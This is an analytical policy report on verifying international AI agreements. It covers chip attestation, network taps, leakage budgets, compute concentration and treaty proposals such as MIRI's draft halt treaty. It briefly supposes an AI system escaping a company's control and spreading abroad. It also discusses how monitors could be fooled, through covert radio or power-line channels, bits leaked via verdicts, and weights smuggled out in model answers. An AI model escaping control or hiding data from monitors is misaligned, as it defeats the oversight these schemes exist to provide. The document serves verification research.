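In hardware attestation, the chip produces the evidence. When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot checks that its system software is an approved version. That software records which model, code and data the chip uses, and signs the record with a private key stored inside the chip. An inspector can check the signature remotely. If the system is secure, a valid signature shows that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

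Matching hashes could then show that the model a company runs for customers is the one that passed a test. Several servers could also confirm a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

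In principle, attestation gives the most exact evidence of any method, because verifiers do not have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. The evidence is reliable only if the private key and the software are protected, and past efforts to protect them have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Anyone who extracts a key can sign false records. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

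Chip security features are harder to use between rival governments, because China would have to trust features from an American designer or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree completely about whether chip features can be used between states. Optimists expect this to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

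A separate secure processor beside each AI chip might be easier to build and inspect. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing a version that reports location would take one to two years, and that producing and installing it would take another year.

Some designs go further and prevent chips from running without a licence, which would turn a verification system into an enforcement system. A government whose hospitals and banks depended on those chips would have good reason to worry about who issued the licences, even if inspectors learned nothing about its models. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger.

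### Raising detection without raising disclosure

Inspectors who could read all of an operator's code would not need most of this technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often make up for immature tools. The main benefit of the new tools is that they could provide similar evidence without requiring a government to show its models to a rival.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, better detection also gives the monitor a military advantage. Confidential methods are meant to improve detection without giving that advantage. They could check more computations, and more thoroughly, while releasing only a verdict. They also weaken Vaynman and Volpe's case for calling AI a "dead zone" for arms control, because a sealed computer, rather than inspectors, would examine the inside of AI systems.

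*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents such tools as a way to make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. That describes the goal fairly, but the inspected party would still have to trust several things.

The operator would have to trust the monitoring equipment in its data centre. A network tap has access to confidential traffic, so a compromised tap could leak some of it. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator's own device then retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope, which is far easier than examining a modern chip.

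The sealed computers are harder to secure because they run complicated programs on the actual weights. Cankaya would install at least three sets, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and release an answer only if their results match. Each government then relies mainly on its own machines, though it still has to trust the guards, walls and power supply around them.

The verdicts themselves could also leak information. If dishonest equipment could turn each of 3,000 daily verdicts into one stolen bit, it would collect about 137 kilobytes a year. A frontier model's weights are millions of times larger, so they would be safe. But 137 kilobytes is about 50 pages of text, more than enough to describe a new training method. Cross-checking would expose most false verdicts, and a cap on technical faults would limit the rest, but Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

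Confidential computing also does not hide where the data centres are. A government that expected air strikes on them might object to a chip registry for the same reason Iran gives for keeping out nuclear inspectors.

### Prototypes and measurements in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and its checking method, DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. That independence makes Lucid's site the more valuable test, since designers are rarely the best people to find weaknesses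 in their own systems. Both pilots are far smaller than a frontier data centre.

The complete network tap is still a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A government could afford to build one and find out fairly soon whether the idea works.

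There is less evidence on leakage, and much of it concerns secrets leaking out of a company rather than to an inspector. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes an isolated server that regenerates a random sample of a model's answers to check for signs that someone is smuggling out the model's weights by hiding them in the answers. According to Cankaya, this work lowers the upper limit on how much information could be hidden this way by orders of magnitude.

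An operator might also try to get the results of forbidden work past the network taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that keeping such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely. One kilobit per second comes to about 4 gigabytes a year, which is a tiny part of a frontier model but a lot of text.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the sealed computers. The obstacle is the computing time they require. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about 28 days, or 100 chips less than seven hours. That may be practical for checking a sample of computations,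 though frontier models are much larger. Most such systems also require the operator to publish the model's basic structure, which many developers keep secret.

Other researchers are trying to make each check smaller. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a model into blocks and saves hashes at the boundaries, so that protected hardware has to rerun only the blocks a client selects. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a randomly chosen path through the model instead of the whole calculation. The basic version also requires the checker to consult parts of the true weights, so it saves computing power more than it protects secrets.

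### How the published rankings compare

The main reports mostly sort verification methods by how soon they could work or how hard they would be to cheat, and none ranks them by intrusiveness. Harack, Trager and colleagues sort agreements instead in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could already verify a project to pool AI resources, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

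| Source | Most usable early on | Needs more development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Thiergart | Registries, visits, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers and limits on connections between chips | Trusted facilities for rerunning computations, and secure processors in or beside chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Network taps, power sensors and chip features |
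| Harack and colleagues | A state's own satellites and intelligence, for the broad picture | Monitoring devices in data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify | Chip features secure against states |

Satellites and declarations do well on both the intrusiveness ranking and these readiness rankings because they need little access and little new technology. States could start visits soon but might refuse them as too intrusive, while attestation might reveal very little but is not yet secure. States that want an agreement quickly may therefore have to accept more intrusion than states that can wait.

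The sources also disagree about chip registries. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership and location of chips less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the tradeoff between transparency and security is sharpest when basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. Baker and colleagues are probably right about commercial secrets, since a competitor would gain more from a model than from the location of the chips. The UN board's concern seems more serious for a government that fears an attack.

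Agreement among these four sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote or advised on several of them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and Harack reports, and Scher also worked on the Harack report. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) shares no authors with the other papers. It was written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it describes as complementary. It says that finding arrangements the US and China would both accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

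*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a paper by Dong published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a few hints about what China might accept. Dong favours repeatable tests by third parties, records that reveal tampering, and cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights. These are close to what the Western reports propose. But Dong is a scholar, and the Chinese government could take a different view once inspectors asked to install equipment in a particular building.

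## Whether concentrated computing power reduces the number of states needed

An AI agreement would need inspectors, or at least their equipment, wherever developers train the largest models, and few countries have data centres big enough for that. If those countries could agree on intrusive checks, they would not have to soften the rules to attract 150 others with nothing to inspect. Their agreement would resemble the strict poison treaty in the opening example, but with even fewer members.

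### Where the chips are and who controls them

The figures below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the industry, and its figures are estimates.

| What is counted | Where it is concentrated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of AI compute supplied since 2022 | United States, then China | 72% and about 10% |
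| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% |
| Use at the end of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta | Probably under half |
| Chip design, by share of all AI compute | Nvidia | Over 60% |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | Almost all |
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML, in the Netherlands | All sold commercially |

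The first two rows have similar percentages but measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad, and that Chinese companies can rent chips outside China. The user can also change while the chips stay in place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. A register of chips and their owners would not have recorded this change of user.

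One training run could therefore involve up to three governments: the one that can let inspectors into the building, the one that regulates the chips' owner, and the one that regulates the developer. Liu and Turobov (2026) caution in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor a plant's location is enough by itself to establish government control.

China would object to Taiwan joining any treaty as a state. But the IAEA already inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under an arrangement involving the United States, so a similar arrangement for chip factories seems possible.

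### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states want to host more of the chips. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that in July 2026 the United States made it easier to export Nvidia's AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as competing for work that American technology companies are thinking of moving abroad.

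If an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi, Washington could regulate the company, but only the Emirati government could admit inspectors. Host countries could do so through a separate agreement, as America's allies did under the INF Treaty, without a vote on the main treaty.

Host states might still worry about what inspectors would reveal. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A host near Iran has good reason to take that risk seriously.

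However, the number of large hosts may grow slowly. Lokshin (2026) modelled 85 countries in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* and found that the cost of producing compute differs between them by only 12 to 20 per cent, because they all pay world prices for hardware. Cheap electricity therefore gives a country only a small advantage, which weak data laws or unstable regulation can easily cancel. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of global compute, Europe 5 per cent, and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with 69 per cent.

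### When a leading state prefers a small coalition

Training is even more concentrated than chips. In Dror Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the activity that worries people.

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, explain why a dominant state might want a small group anyway. In their model, a leading state chooses its partners and demands the same effort, *a*, from each of them. Effort costs a member *a*ᶜ and adds *w*ᵢ*a*ᵇ to a benefit that every state enjoys, where *w*ᵢ is the member's size, *b* is less than 1 and *c* is more than 1. If a member shirks, everyone stops contributing for *T* rounds. A state will keep contributing only if it is big enough:

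*w*ᵢ ≥ [(1 − δᵀ⁺¹)*a*ᶜ⁻ᵇ − (δ − δᵀ⁺¹)(*C* + *w*ₕ)] / (1 − δ)

In Coe and Vaynman's model, *C* is the combined size of the leader's partners, *w*ₕ is the leader's size, and δ discounts future rounds. The right-hand side rises with *a*, so a more demanding agreement needs larger members. A small state makes the same effort as a large one but adds little to the total, so it is more tempted to leave the effort to others. The leader also has trouble threatening small states, because stopping all cooperation to punish one of them would hurt the leader more than ignoring that state's failure to contribute.

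In one of their examples, the leader has a size of 0.86 and the other five states have sizes of 0.85, 0.75, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.02. If all five join, the leader can demand an effort of 13.89 and gets a payoff of 7.955. Without the smallest state, it can demand 14.98 and gets a slightly higher payoff of 7.958, so it leaves that state out. Leaving out the next smallest as well would cut its payoff to 6.263.

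Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of hypothetical worlds. In those with many small states, they increased the leader's size from 0.65 to 1 while holding the others' combined size at 2. The average effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, and its partners' share of the other states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 per cent.

This supports a small, demanding AI agreement, but the model leaves out some of the main difficulties. Outsiders in the model enjoy the benefit without contributing, whereas an outsider to an AI agreement could do more damage by training the kind of AI system that members had given up. The model also assumes that members have no secrets and that everyone soon notices shirking. The United States has about two and a half times as much compute as all other countries combined, but the leader in the simulations was at most half the size of the others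 combined.

The model is more useful for explaining how a leader can attract members. If the leader can exclude non-contributors from the benefit using few resources, every state joins, and larger leaders have a stronger preference for exclusion. Governments cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of AI restraint, but they can deny outsiders chips. Restricting chip exports could work like the trade penalty in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the advantage that chip buyers have few other suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

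### How a fixed threshold lets in more states

Suppose an agreement covers any training run above 10²⁶ operations. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Reaching the threshold in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 such chips running without interruption.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years the same capability would need a thirty-sixth as much computation, or about 900 of the same chips for 90 days.

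The table shows what this would mean for a government that wanted to match today's capability, at an assumed $30,000 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The power figure includes cooling and other equipment.

| Years from now | Chips needed | Cost of chips | Power | Countries with enough chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32,000 | $960 million | 45 MW | 14 |
| 1 | 5,400 | $160 million | 7.5 MW | 20 |
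| 2 | 900 | $27 million | 1.3 MW | 27 |
| 3 | 150 | $4.5 million | 0.2 MW | 33 |

The last column is only an illustration. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If 18 per cent of them are outside the United States and China, other countries have about 3.6 million. The calculation assumes, for the example, that the one with the most has 900,000 and that each of the others has a quarter fewer than the one before. It also assumes that a government could use every chip in its territory. If it could use only a tenth of them, the number of countries would rise from 6 to 19 over two years instead of from 14 to 27.

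More countries would have enough computing power as the supply of chips grows. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If every country's stock grew that fast, 33 countries would have enough after two years.

The sixfold rate is the most important assumption. At threefold a year, the run would still need about 3,600 chips after two years, while at tenfold it would need only about 320. Small projects may also gain less than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Switching to the transformer from the older design was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and by about 28 in runs of 10¹⁷. A government with 900 chips might therefore not get the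 full benefit of methods that its larger rivals developed.

Whether the extra countries matter depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is that one country gets far ahead of the rest, a government that takes two years to match today's models poses little threat, and the agreement can stay small. If the danger is that models reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, every country with such a model matters.

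Members could lower the threshold each year as algorithms improve. But a limit low enough to cover training runs on 900 chips would apply to many universities and ordinary companies, and a site drawing 1.3 megawatts is very hard to identify by satellite. Inspectors would need access to many more buildings, in more countries, to enforce the same limit on capability. Concentrated compute therefore eases the tradeoff between intrusiveness and participation for a few years, but algorithmic progress gradually makes it harder again.

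### Frontier models that are already below the line

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would already exclude many of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

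Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. An agreement that counted only the initial training would miss the source of that improvement.

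The day after Kaplan's disclosure, a pseudonymous commenter called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors would already be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If groups too small to be watched could also exploit the advances, publishing them would help secret projects.

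Another commenter replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. This commenter guessed that Anthropic's stronger Fable model may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that newer methods may have made training about three times as efficient. Training an equivalent model would then still take about 10²⁶ operations. A third commenter thought the main effect was to shorten how long a pause could last, because covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed. That seems right to the extent that inspectors rely on size to find hidden projects.

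### Two members with the most to hide

A small agreement leaves out the countries that would be easiest to inspect. The United States and China, which would remain, have the most valuable models and the strongest reasons to distrust each other's inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, having fewer members does not reduce what a rival learns from access. But it lets negotiators write rules for particular buildings and equipment, as the two INF parties did at Votkinsk.

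The United States also has about seven times as much compute as China, so a freeze would preserve a large American lead, as the missile freeze that Moscow refused in 1964 would have done. China would presumably want something in return, perhaps access to chips. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, instead urges democracies to use a "narrow window to pull ahead". A coalition of democracies could control much of the chip supply, but it would have no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

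### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run or modify them. A country that downloads one skips the training run. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models such as China's DeepSeek as not far behind the leading models in quality. Some are also small. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters and can run on a single H100 chip. Stanford HAI reports that it achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

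An agreement could still limit the spread of future models if it bound the governments with jurisdiction over the companies that publish the best ones, again mainly China and the United States. A few states may therefore be enough to control the release of a dangerous model, but even universal membership would not recover weights already in circulation.

### What supply controls and the need for compute can do

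Supply controls offer some protection against states outside the agreement. Nearly all the best chips pass through a few companies, so those companies' home governments could block supply to non-members and require everyone else to register their chips. Today's unregistered chips would soon be a small part of the total if the stock keeps growing at its current rate. They would still be a problem for a threshold as strict as 900 chips, which is less than one in 20,000 of those sold by the end of 2025.

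Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total and enough for 20 simultaneous runs of 32,000 chips each. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Controls that let through this many chips can slow a large national programme, but they will not reliably stop a project that needs a few thousand.

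A better reply to the threshold problem is that an AI programme needs compute for more than the final training run. Developers also run many experiments to find methods that reduce the compute the final run needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes advances that take a huge number of operations to develop from those that take few operations but need many chips at once, such as better ways of dividing work between chips. Restricting compute may therefore slow the efficiency gains themselves. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume this link, without testing it, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

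This favours limits on a developer's total research compute over limits on single runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent, and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a shift on that scale would involve hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than a company could easily hide. However, a covert project that copied published methods would not need most of this research compute, so members have a reason to keep important advances secret.

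Large-scale use also takes a lot of compute. A government that secretly trained a model on 900 chips could run the model on those chips, but could not offer it to a whole economy or keep millions of copies working. This would limit the government's economic and military advantage, but it would matter much less for a cyberattack or a weapon design, which might need only a few copies. The limit on large-scale use is also weakening, since Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

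## Where existing and proposed AI agreements fall between wide and well verified

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, but no binding AI agreement includes both. Other governments have signed broad agreements that leave out one or both of them, and the two have dealt with each other only informally. None of these arrangements limits the size of a training run or lets inspectors into a data centre.

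### What governments have agreed so far

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they promise | How anyone checks | Notable absentees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the United States, Britain and the European Union | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | National oversight bodies and reports to other members | China and Russia |
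| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | To cooperate on beneficial, safe and fair AI | Nothing reported | The United States |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and about ten companies | Common tests, incident reports and ways to shut models down | Outside evaluation of some models | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Incident alerts, proposed September 2026 | The United States, with no Chinese answer at the time | To warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security | Nothing reported | All other states |
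| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | The United States and China | To keep humans involved in military decisions | Nothing reported | All other states |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a convention on AI that other states can also join. It is the only agreement in the table with detailed legal duties, but these bind only states that ratify it, and the United States has signed but not ratified. The convention mainly covers how governments use AI. States that join can apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. They need not apply it to national security activities, and it excludes defence and most research, so a frontier training run could fall largely outside it.

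China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. The founding agreement commits it to the principles of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organization's membership is wide, but China probably owns most of the compute it covers.

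President Macron's Paris Call is a political declaration whose signatories promise to develop common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive findings, and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave an initial list of six states. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone a day later.

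The French text of the declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text list verification among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian text omits it. The difference may be only a late edit, since the declaration creates no international body to verify anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so the call covers more than its list of states suggests. But their own government did not sign, and nobody can hold the companies to their promises. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

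The American proposal for incident alerts is narrower. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, describing it as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls, which China most wanted to discuss, out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 September in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that China had not said whether it accepted.

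Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that use AI, but then spoke only of "major" operations. A drone choosing its own target might violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

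Checking compliance would be extremely hard, because an inspector would need to see inside military command systems to learn whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. The obligation may also be shallow, since both governments have their own reasons not to let software start a war.

### A wide agreement with light reporting

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but criminals could use one against any of them. A country with no AI chips could still benefit from a quick warning that an AI system had found a new way to attack hospital computers. This is a good reason to invite every state and ask only for incident reports, common tests and some published results. Such an agreement would expose few secrets, and research on environmental treaties suggests that light monitoring does not keep many countries out.

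Reporting works best when the reporting government wants others to know. If an AI system escapes a company's control and spreads abroad, its government may need foreign help to stop it. A government that is secretly training a forbidden model has no such reason to report it. The Soviet Union made biological weapons while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on its members' honesty.

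A wide AI agreement that needed consensus would probably have trouble adding stronger checks later, especially with the United States and China both inside it. The biological weapons treaty is a discouraging precedent, because its members have discussed verification on and off since 1991 and any one of them can block a decision.

### Copying nuclear safeguards

An agency modelled on the IAEA could combine wide membership with closer checks. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that such an agency might eventually have to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. Members would declare their chips, and the agency would account for them. States with very few chips could accept a simpler arrangement, as states with little nuclear material now do with the IAEA.

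Nuclear safeguards are strictest for states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this division would inspect countries with few chips and largely exempt the United States and China. Optional levels of inspection would create a similar problem if the largest developers chose the lowest level, as Brazil and Iran have done with their enrichment plants.

The more useful precedent is the bargain behind nuclear safeguards, in which states get access to civilian nuclear technology if they let inspectors monitor how they use it. An AI agreement could offer chips on the same terms. Governments would have to apply those terms to the countries that already have the most chips, unlike the nuclear treaty, which did not require inspections of the states it recognized as having nuclear weapons.

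### An intrusive halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI have drafted a treaty that tries to do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think it could otherwise cause human extinction, and that a halt might have to last for decades.

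| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low partly to leave a margin for better training methods, but that margin is shrinking. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a training run at the limit in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run four to eleven times larger did in August 2025. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked.

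Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The difficulty is finding chips that a government wants to hide. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Under their assumptions about speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about twelve days. To detect sites of that size, the treaty would depend heavily on honest local authorities and whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum.

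Inspectors, cameras and other equipment would constantly monitor declared sites. The draft allows less physical access at military and intelligence sites, which its drafters acknowledge other members might consider unfair. Members could request challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval.

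But approval requires consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The draft would therefore let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by denying the accused state a vote. The other country could treat a veto as evidence of guilt, but inspectors would still be kept out.

The draft also gives both governments everything the treaty's technical body learns, unfiltered. This should help them trust the results, but it gives up one of the main protections in the chemical treaty, under which inspectors' confidential reports stay with the agency. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would increase what a rival gains from each inspection. The halt might reduce that gain somewhat, because secrets about training large models are less useful when nobody may train them, but they would become useful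 again if the treaty collapsed.

Non-members could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. These "Protective Actions" could also target members. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips before it left.

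Scher and colleagues argue that anything less would only delay the danger. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If they are right about the danger, their severe terms make sense, because a treaty that misses even one successful project would fail completely.

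Even then, the enforcement plan is risky. Members would promise not to treat justified strikes as provocation, but a nuclear-armed country whose data centres had been bombed might well retaliate. The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They suggest starting with joint declarations and confidential disclosures, which are closer to what the United States and China are now discussing.

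### A narrow agreement to declare large training runs

Daley considers a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let a joint technical office monitor it. They could still train models of any size. Each would get a warning before the other made a large advance, and would be less likely to respond to rumours with a crash programme.

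The two governments would first have to want such warnings. The country that is ahead may agree to them if it expects its small lead to disappear soon, because it could be the one taken by surprise next time. But if it thinks its lead could become permanent, a declaration would only help its rival catch up. Daley does not claim that the two countries have enough common interest for a deal, and better verification could not create that interest.

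Even willing governments could run into a loop:

1. An AI developer fears that monitoring will reveal more than the size of a run. The timing of its reports might show how often it runs experiments, and breakdowns might show how reliable its chips are. A rival could also store the data and learn more from them later with better AI.
2. The developer's government therefore restricts what monitors can see.
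3. The monitors are less certain whether the country is complying.
4. Legislators and officials in the other country, some of whom oppose any agreement, point to that uncertainty and demand more access.
5. The demand makes the first government more afraid of spying, so it restricts access further.

Better data analysis helps monitors detect violations, but it also helps them infer secrets, so the inspected country may respond by sharing less data.

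Daley draws the steps from arms control history but has no AI agreement on which to test them together. The American retreat over INF inspections in 1987 suggests that reciprocity can lead officials who want a deal to demand less intrusive inspections, because they fear for their own secrets. It will not restrain a senator who demands stricter inspections to prevent a deal.

Daley suggests several ways to slow the loop. Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from the other information it collects, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors kept. Both sides should test possible ways to cheat before negotiators commit, so that any new demand for access has to be based on a tested weakness. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

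The warning also has to arrive in time. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days, monitors notice something suspicious on day 40, and arguments over access last 60 days. By then the developer has finished the model and may have copied it. An agreement like this would need continuous monitoring, a much faster way to settle disputes, and cooperation from third countries that host American or Chinese chips. It could still miss improvements that need no large training run, such as giving an existing model more computing time to work through a problem.

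### Waiting

Given these difficulties, a government could decide not to sign anything yet. One reason to wait is that a register of data centres could serve as a list of targets. Another is that monitoring tools that reveal only whether a country is complying are still prototypes, so a country that waits a few years might get the same assurance while revealing much less. A bad agreement could also be hard to replace, because its threshold might become obsolete while its consensus rule kept members from changing it.

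Waiting also avoids the risk that some countries would comply with an agreement while others secretly broke it. Journalists, courts and employees make it harder for a democracy to hide a large AI project, whereas a closed government may expect to keep one secret. Bessent has called the lead of American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Someone who accepts that view would not give up any of that lead in exchange for promises that nobody can verify.

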